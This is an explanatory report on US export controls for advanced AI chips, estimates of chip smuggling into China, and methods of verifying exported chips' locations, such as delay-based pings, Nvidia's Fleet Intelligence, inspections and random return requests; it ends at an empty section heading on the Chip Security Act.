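# Chip location verification and conditional access to AI computing power

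## Export controls on AI chips: refusing a sale and selling on conditions

Chip location verification is any method of confirming that an exported chip is where its export authorization allows it to be. The idea comes from United States trade policy. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, above all to China, but it has had few ways to find out where a chip goes after the seller ships it. If it could check, it could in principle replace some refusals with conditional access to computing power, which means allowing sales on terms that continue to bind the buyer after delivery.

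### The chips and the licence

An advanced AI chip is a processor that multiplies large grids of numbers by running thousands of calculations in parallel. Most of these chips descend from graphics processors, so they are commonly called GPUs. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 percent. Amounts of AI computing power are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, from 2023. The H200 is a more powerful version of that chip, and the Blackwell series is the next generation.

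Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using a huge body of text. A single chip would need centuries to train a leading model and could not hold it in memory, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A company needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, though a few dozen smuggled ones are useful to a university laboratory. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 Institute for Progress paper arguing for tighter controls, described orders from three Chinese firms for 1.3 million chips as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest computing cluster in the world, which puts Colossus at roughly 200,000 chips.

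The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In its list of controlled items, classification number 3A090 covers chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 chip performs a little under 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

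A firm that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination needs an export licence, which is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a particular item to a named buyer and place, often with conditions. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes this as the normal treatment of the highest-performance chips bound for China since 2022. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh each application on its evidence. Firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default, so when BIS moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications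 a year (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### Four policies

**Denial** means refusing to license a sale to a country or buyer, whatever assurances the buyer offers. Blackwell chips for China are the nearest current example. They exceed the performance ceiling in the January 2026 rule, so the presumption of denial still applies to them. (A presumption leaves room for exceptions, so this is denial in practice more than in law.)

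**Unconditional sale** means the chip ships without a licence and the buyer takes on no continuing duties beyond those in general law. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned data-centre company could buy Nvidia's best servers this way. Passing them on to China without a licence would have broken US law, but the company did not have to report their location regularly to BIS.

A **conditional sale** is a sale on stated terms that continue to bind the buyer after delivery. H200 sales to China are conditional because the recipient must keep screening the people who use the chips remotely.

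With **rented access**, the customer pays to run its programs on chips in somebody else's data centre, and no chips are delivered to it. Press reports summarized in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* describe Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as the largest customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that fills data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia hardware. As of April 2026, *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, described such renting as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. Location checks don't prevent rented access, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

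### From the 2022 controls to the present mix

The October 2022 controls set performance limits for chips sold to China, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell just within them. Chinese firms bought these chips legally, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. BIS then changed the technical parameters to cover both chips, in a rule effective November 17, 2023. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rule also introduced a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buying company has its headquarters. For example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence just as its parent did.

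In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the top category of chips worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with eighteen close allies keeping nearly free access. The US would continue to deny licences for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, from Poland to the United Arab Emirates, got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and data-centre operators that accepted security and reporting terms could buy beyond it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the stated aim as giving access to those willing to abide by safety and security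 measures. The rule made conditional sale the policy for most of the world, but it was never tested because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but the government relented in July. In August the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and its rival Advanced Micro Devices could sell in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) recounts. China then restricted imports of the H20.

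Exporters also became unsure which rules still applied after the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to clarify in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 headquarters test still applied and that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the two main parts of the latest change, made in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence when they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other embargoed countries with computing capacity above 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, and any serious training run would need more. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with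 an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting duties.

Between January 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian buyer went from needing no licence, to facing an announced quota, to needing no licence again, and then to needing one. That record affects how credible any later promise of stable terms in return for good conduct would be.

### Why information is the bottleneck

All of these rules depend on somebody being able to tell where a chip is and who owns it, but usually nobody can. Nvidia sells chips mostly to companies that build servers, which sell to data-centre operators and AI laboratories, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow, tends to happen near the end of that chain.

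Grunewald and Fist describe a case that The Information, a technology news site, reported from interviews with smugglers and distributors. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, an order worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect the chips. The chips stayed there for some weeks, during which an inspection would have found nothing wrong, and were then sent to China.

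The law gives exporters little reason to check more carefully where their chips end up. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but reportedly hesitates to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have an incentive to do the minimum of checking and otherwise know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. Consistent with this, Gregory Allen, founder of the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, told NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Nvidia's export-control executives acknowledged to him in 2025 that they had not read news reports documenting smugglers' tactics.

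The government has few resources to fill the gap. According to the CNAS paper, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. The estimated profits from three reported smuggling cases that year were larger than that budget.

An agency that cannot tell an honest Malaysian buyer from a front company can do little except treat both alike. It can let both buy and accept some leakage, or it can require licences for the whole country. The November 2026 rule appears to take the second approach. This is the best argument that better information could reduce refusals, though such information would help only buyers whom BIS would approve if it could identify them.

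### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, but Grunewald and Fist estimated that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled two smuggling pathways, broke each into factors such as the number of vendors and the chips each vendor sells in a year, set plausible ranges for these from press reports, and combined the pathways by probability. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled hardware, some of which they thought were probably fake. Their estimate gives little guidance on policy because it implies that smuggled chips supplied anywhere from 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

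Epoch AI's newer estimate, which runs through the end of 2025, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure measures computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. Counted in individual chips, Epoch's estimate for 2024 is 169,000, close to the CNAS figure. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because Epoch based its model of the Chinese resale market on the CNAS model. Epoch's second method starts with publicly alleged cases and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling, using a guess that investigators catch about a quarter of all smuggling. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, on which no court has ruled.

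Courts have established a much smaller amount of smuggling. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. By November 2026 the government had charged seventeen people in six investigations.

Documentary research firmly establishes that the trade exists but gives only weak evidence of its size. A September study by C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, in a little over six months. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Costello (2026) reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government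 procurement records for the data firm WireScreen and found controlled Nvidia chips named in notices on official military channels. The C4ADS sums are tiny beside the CNAS and Epoch estimates. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, which is plausible because it counted only chips that a document mentions explicitly, but the records are not enough to determine by how much.

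The Super Micro case is the largest one to reach an indictment. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of Super Micro Computer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and sent at least $510 million of them to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, while dummy servers stood in for the real ones at inspections. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but they put a specific value only on the $510 million. The defendants are presumed innocent.

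The case against Megaspeed is further from proven. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage, or at sites Nvidia did not visit. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The two departments announced no charges in their joint statement of November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to re-export such chips since July 2025. It says it never granted one to Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and it is working with customs officials to find out whether any chips left the country anyway, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează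 o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

For most of this period, Nvidia denied that its chips were being diverted. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. In December 2025 Nvidia said its review of Megaspeed had found no diversion, although it had put the company on its no-sell list six months earlier. It also argues that smuggling is a poor business because smuggled chips get no service, support or updates. "No evidence" is a weak defence because Nvidia had limited knowledge of its own distribution chain and limited reason to learn more.

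Huang gave up his general denial on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He still maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything and that it has no proof against Megaspeed. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the diversion somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

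Advocates of location verification make a similar case. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of receiving them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks by law. But a government with better information would not necessarily sell more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed for Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, argued that the tool makes sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access at all. The same article raises the concern that foreign governments will distrust chips that report to an American authority and look for a supplier that has fewer requirements. It is still unclear whether the United States would refuse fewer sales if it could see where its chips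 are, and whether buyers who have watched the rules change three times in two years would trust the terms it offered.

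## How the location of an exported chip can be checked

The US government could check the location of an exported chip electronically or through inspectors. In the electronic check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Inspectors can visit the data centre, watch it on video, ask the owner to send a chip back, or accept a written statement from the owner. The electronic check is cheap enough to repeat every day, but it works only if the chip is switched on and connected to a network. Inspectors can examine a chip that is still in its crate, but there are few inspectors and many chips.

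### Why not GPS?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains why satellite positioning would work badly for checking where a chip is. GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and faking them can cost as little as $200. Positioning from nearby phone masts or wifi routers is accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but it depends on insecure public systems, and the chip would typically need an added antenna. Both methods suit owners who want to know where a device is, but the owner of an exported chip may be trying to hide it.

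Delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification, times a chip's reply to a known server to calculate the maximum distance between them. It gives up precision for security. IAPS puts its precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. This is too coarse to identify a building, but export controls mostly concern countries, and a few hundred kilometres is often precise enough to show that a chip is outside China. In 2024, IAPS thought that verification for this narrow purpose was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that locating a chip anywhere in the world still needed work.

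### A check, step by step

Suppose that a company has declared a chip to be in a data centre near Singapore. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Before any check, the manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and gives the verifier a matching public key. A registry lists the chip's identifier, its owner and its declared location.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock. This is the challenge. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
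3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. With the public key, the landmark can confirm that the secret key produced the signature, without ever seeing the secret key. This proof of identity is cryptographic attestation.
4. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives. The chip's own clock plays no part.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance. If no forbidden place lies within that distance, the chip passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the verifier tries again or uses another landmark.

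The timing part of this check is new, but phone networks already do the identity part. Every mobile phone has a unique number, which the network compares with a list of stolen phones before letting the phone connect.

Recent Nvidia chips can already attest to their identity, and Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the technology on H100s. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the H100 prototype as rudimentary. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips have the necessary communication hardware, so the manufacturer would only have to issue a firmware update. Somebody would still have to build the network of landmarks and keep the registry.

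Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to run the check with the nearest landmark. An owner would use IAPS's design to support a claim about a chip's approximate location. The verifier would learn nothing about what the chip was computing, and IAPS stresses that the design would not let anyone monitor chips unilaterally.

### From a delay to a distance

Let T be the round-trip time on the landmark's clock, and P the part of it that the chip spent producing its signature. The signal was travelling for the remaining T − P. It had to cover the distance d to the chip and then the same distance back, so 2d can be no more than the signal's top speed v multiplied by its travel time. Dividing by two gives the bound:

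d ≤ v × (T − P) / 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the round trip takes 5 milliseconds after subtracting the processing time. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the maximum distance would be 750 km.

A cautious verifier uses the 750 km figure. The 500 km figure assumes that the signal travelled through ordinary glass fibre all the way, which the landmark cannot verify. Some signals travel faster than that (radio waves in air move at almost the vacuum speed of light), but none travels faster than light in a vacuum. The 750 km bound therefore holds for any route or medium, provided that the timing is accurate.

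Using the looser bound does little harm in Singapore. A circle with a radius of 750 km includes peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and the edge of southern Thailand, but Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away. Any net round trip below about 12 milliseconds would rule out Hainan. However, a 5-millisecond reply cannot show whether a chip is in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. If the export licence names a single building, the check can confirm only part of what the licence requires.

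The verifier needs similar caution with processing time, because each millisecond it subtracts shrinks the bound by 150 km. If it allows 7 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only 5, the bound will be 300 km too small. The safe choice is to subtract the shortest time in which that model of chip could produce a signature. Consistency therefore matters more than speed. A chip that always takes 50 milliseconds to sign causes no difficulty, but if a chip takes anywhere from 5 to 15, the verifier can safely subtract only 5, and the variation can add up to 1,500 km to the bound.

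Repeating the check helps because congestion and detours can only add time. If the verifier collects a hundred replies, the fastest gives the tightest upper limit on the chip's distance. Extra landmarks can narrow the location further. A chip within 750 km of one landmark and 400 km of another must be in the overlap of the two circles.

### A data centre near the Chinese border

Location is much harder to verify in northern Vietnam than in Singapore, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from China. If a data centre lay on the way to the border, 110 km from a landmark in Hanoi and 30 km from Chinese territory, a signal would need 1.1 milliseconds for the round trip even through a perfectly straight fibre. The cautious bound would then be 300 × 1.1 / 2 = 165 km, which reaches about 25 km into China. An honest owner's chips would therefore fail the check even under the best possible conditions.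 In practice, cables follow roads and pass through routers, so the bound would be larger still.

Adding landmarks further south would not fix this. They would shrink the area where the chip could be, but that area always surrounds the chip's true position, and it would have to extend less than 30 km north of the chip to exclude China.

The verifier could put a landmark beside the data centre. If the landmark were 30 km from the border, a round trip under 0.2 milliseconds, after subtracting processing time, would rule out China, but an error of 0.2 milliseconds in the allowance for processing would use up the whole margin. Somebody would also have to keep the landmark secure at or near a site that the chips' owner controls. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks close to places with a high risk of diversion, which would let the method cover more sites. For a data centre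 right on the border, though, an inspector or a camera is probably better.

### Slow and missing replies

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near because no accident can make a signal arrive early. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far, since the network may be congested, a broken cable may have forced the signal onto a longer route, or the chip may be busy. The online forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* attributes false alarms to formulas that treat congestion as constant, when it changes with the traffic at the moment of the check. It proposes measuring two components of the delay separately.

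A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the owner may have smuggled the chip to Shenzhen or switched it off to replace a fan.

False alarms matter because legitimate chips greatly outnumber diverted ones. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 100 of them, and 1 percent of the rest fail the check on a given day for innocent reasons. The verifier sees about 1,100 failures, only about 9 percent of them from smuggled chips. Waiting would help a lot, because most legitimate chips would answer within a few days. A list of chips that had been silent for a month would be much shorter, and smuggled chips would probably make up a larger share of it. IAPS also suggests watching for a lasting change in a chip's usual reply time, which could mean that somebody has moved the chip or that the data centre has changed its network connection.

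If a smuggled chip stops responding, the verifier learns that it is missing and can see in the registry who had it last, but not where it went. The registry is as important as the timing because without a list of the chips that should respond, nobody would notice that one had stopped. The system would not cover chips sold before the registry existed until their owners enrolled them.

### Keys, landmarks and chips in transit

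The distance bound applies to whatever device signed the reply, so it is only as reliable as the identity check. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the stored key. A valid signature would then no longer prove which device produced it. The landmarks also need protection, since measurements from a compromised landmark cannot be trusted.

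The method would also miss diversion in transit because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, a chip cannot answer a challenge while on a ship or in a warehouse. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for each chip's first successful check. A buyer that sent its chips straight on to China would miss the deadline, but the regulator would find out only after the chips were gone.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the opponent. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate a delay-based system, but thinks that adding a central registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state actors. That is less reassuring when the destination is China, whose government might help. But the smugglers in the known cases relied on shell companies and dummy servers, which a timed, signed reply would have made much less useful. AI Frontiers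 argues more modestly that even an insecure check would give BIS an early signal of suspicious activity and so raise the smuggler's risk of getting caught.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking every advanced chip was not currently viable and could do more harm than good. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's later product have weakened the claim about feasibility by showing that a cooperative owner can run the check. They have not shown that the check would stop a dishonest owner from faking a chip's location.

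Tee and Happel propose avoiding the problem of stored keys by identifying chips from their physical differences. Chips of the same model differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfect, and a verifier could measure these differences and use them as a fingerprint. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in what they call small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large registry. A method that makes no mistakes in 30 trials could still have a true error rate of almost 10 percent, and with 100,000 registered chips even one error in a thousand would mean a hundred misidentified GPUs. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognisable through years of heat and wear.

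### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working system is opt-in commercial software that Nvidia announced in December 2025, which would help data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and performance of their GPUs. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The location feature would start with the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia was looking for ways to support two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Ampere.

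Customers install Nvidia's monitoring software, which collects data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch off a GPU or change how it behaves. This makes it much weaker than an operating licence, a digital permission that a chip would need to run. Jacobs thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. This was a fair criticism of the optional version, since a company that planned to resell its chips in China had no reason to sign up.

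The product became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says it validates GPU inventory and checks the firmware for tampering. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Proof of identity is therefore weaker for the H100, a Hopper chip, even though developers used it for the early demonstration.

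In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Everyone else could still decline, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

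Nvidia went further on November 30, three days before Huang's public testimony to the Senate, when it said it would require non-US neoclouds (cloud companies specialising in renting out AI computing power) to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to some of these firms. These firms would use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the software is free for customers.

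In a year, the tool went from optional to mandatory for a whole class of foreign buyers, who now have a duty that continues after Nvidia's chips are delivered. Nvidia set these terms before Congress had passed any law on location checks. The Chip Security Act would allow several techniques, including delay-based ones.

It is hard to say how much the requirement will achieve. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes the duty only as providing additional information about where products are. That information will be good evidence if it comes from timed replies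 to secure landmarks, but much weaker evidence if it is just an address reported by the customer.

Fleet Intelligence also has limited coverage. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone imported more than that. The requirement applies only to specialist cloud companies, so a shell company that buys a few hundred servers from a reseller might never come under it. Nvidia both runs the service and sells the chips, which gives it a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. A government that wanted to rely on the results would have good reason to run some landmarks itself or pay an independent body to run them.

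### Inspections, cameras and company certifications

Avellar and Grunewald rate the main ways of checking a chip's location by effectiveness and by the access each requires. They do not rate company certification, a firm's formal statement that its chips are accounted for. The table gives their ratings, with the main cost and weakness of each method.

| Method | Main cost | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
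| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors' time and travel | High | High | Covers one day, and owners can stage it |
| Fixed video cameras | Secure equipment | Fairly high, during set-up | Medium | Fake footage |
| Guided video walkthrough | Staff time on both sides | Fairly high | Medium | Fake footage |
| Random return request | Shipping, secure storage, temporary loss of a chip | Fairly high | High | No record of use in export control |
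| Delay-based verification | Landmark network | Low | High | Only reaches connected chips |
| Export document check | Clerical time | Low | Low | Forged papers |
| Company certification | Very little | Very low | Not rated | Depends on the firm's honesty and knowledge |

These ratings are two researchers' judgments. The "high" ratings for return requests and delay-based verification are forecasts, because no agency has yet used either method to enforce export controls.

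On-site inspection has been tried, and in one case it allegedly failed. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, which Avellar and Grunewald summarize, non-working replicas of servers were repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Comparing the stickers with a list would not have exposed the replicas.

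Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that the company should name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check who is showing them around. Inspectors should also look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. The best test is to power up a sample of chips and make them attest to their identity, which a replica cannot do. Such an inspection combines the physical and electronic methods, and would have been much harder to fake than a count of stickers.

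A visit shows where chips are only on the day it takes place. Better inspection technique would not have helped with the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia, because the real chips were on site at first. Frequent electronic checks would have revealed when the chips stopped responding.

Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS's shipment records show the total a buyer has ever received, not what is at a site now. Only data centres in its validated end-user programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Without good records, an inspector can still catch obvious cases, such as a buyer of thousands of chips whose building could not hold them.

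Inspecting a data centre by video saves the cost of travel. The data centre can install fixed cameras for inspectors to watch remotely, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera, following an auditor's instructions. The main threat to both methods is AI-generated video. Auditors can make deception harder by asking staff to do something unplanned, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can sign their footage cryptographically and film each other, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on another. One small obstacle is that the IAEA's tamper-resistant cameras are not commercially available.

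In the late 1980s, the IAEA concentrated its inspections on particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. The equivalent mistake with chips would be to confirm every month that registered GPUs are in their racks but miss unregistered ones going to China through a different company.

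A company certification is the cheapest and least intrusive option, but it provides no independent evidence. It can still be useful because a manager who must sign a statement has a reason to find out first where the chips went. However, a confident statement can be wrong even when the speaker believes it. Tom's Hardware reports that in November 2026 Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that his company had "counted every one" of its GPUs in Megaspeed's deployments. Yet Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed far fewer GPUs than Megaspeed had imported.

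Checking export documents is a little better, because an auditor can follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs and look for contradictions. Avellar and Grunewald think this would catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Document checks also become impractical once a foreign reseller owns the chips, unless the reseller's government helps the auditor get access to the reseller's records.

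### Asking for a chip back

The most unusual proposal is the random return request, in which BIS would choose a serial number at random from the registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would verify the chip and send it back. Like the time limit in a ping, the deadline is hard to meet if the chip is far away, but it is much looser because a plane can cross several borders in a day. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorized place.

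A handful of requests can reveal a lot. Suppose that 5 percent of an owner's chips are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 0.95, and the chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, which is a little under 0.05. So 59 requests will hit at least one missing chip with a probability of about 95 percent. The size of the fleet hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. What matters is the share that is missing:

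| Share of chips missing | Requests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |

The Megaspeed case shows how useful random checks could be for finding large discrepancies. If the roughly 50,000 unexplained GPUs, out of 136,000 imported, had really left the company, about 37 percent of its chips would have been missing, and seven requests for randomly chosen chips would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If Megaspeed still had the chips, it could have proved it by producing them.

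Small leaks are harder to find. If an owner with 100,000 chips returns all 59 that BIS asks for, BIS can be fairly confident that less than 5 percent are missing, but 5 percent of that fleet is 5,000 chips. If those are H100s, they have several times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. If owners miss the deadline 2 percent of the time for innocent reasons, 59 requests will produce about one failure on average even without smuggling. BIS would therefore have to treat a single failure as a reason to investigate, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, and penalize owners only for what the investigation finds.

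Sending chips to BIS looks like a small burden for owners of older servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year because of faults. Data centres already know how to swap chips, and BIS could lend a replacement while it has the original. In Nvidia's newer Blackwell rack systems, however, several processors share a circuit board, so removing one chip would probably put others out of action too.

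The burden on the government would be heavier, because embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake chip or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### What the checks would cost

The IAPS paper estimated in 2024 that a software-only, delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher figure of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They cite the IAPS paper as their source, so the two estimates are not independent. The difference may come from the number of landmarks. A few servers can show that chips in Singapore are not in China, but good coverage near many borders needs a dense network.

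Even the highest figure, $12.5 million for a year of landmarks, is small compared with the chip trade. It is about a tenth of the price of the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia, and would come to $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips.

Following up failed checks would cost extra and could easily become the larger expense. A system that produced a thousand failures a day with innocent causes would overwhelm BIS's handful of export control officers in Asia. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close its resource gap.

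Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached a similar view of the trade-off after examining methods of location verification. CSET identified ping-based checks and physical inspections as the two best methods, and favoured ping-based checks after a cost-benefit comparison. It concluded that the most effective system would probably rely mostly on ping-based checks and add a small number of physical inspections.

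Avellar and Grunewald would arrange the methods in much the same way. Timed replies would run continuously, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or the shipment was especially risky. These visits require available inspectors with the right to enter the building. Avellar and Grunewald would like BIS-accredited independent auditors to do much of this work, but no accreditation scheme exists. For now, the job falls to a few government officers and Nvidia.

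## What the Chip Security Act would require

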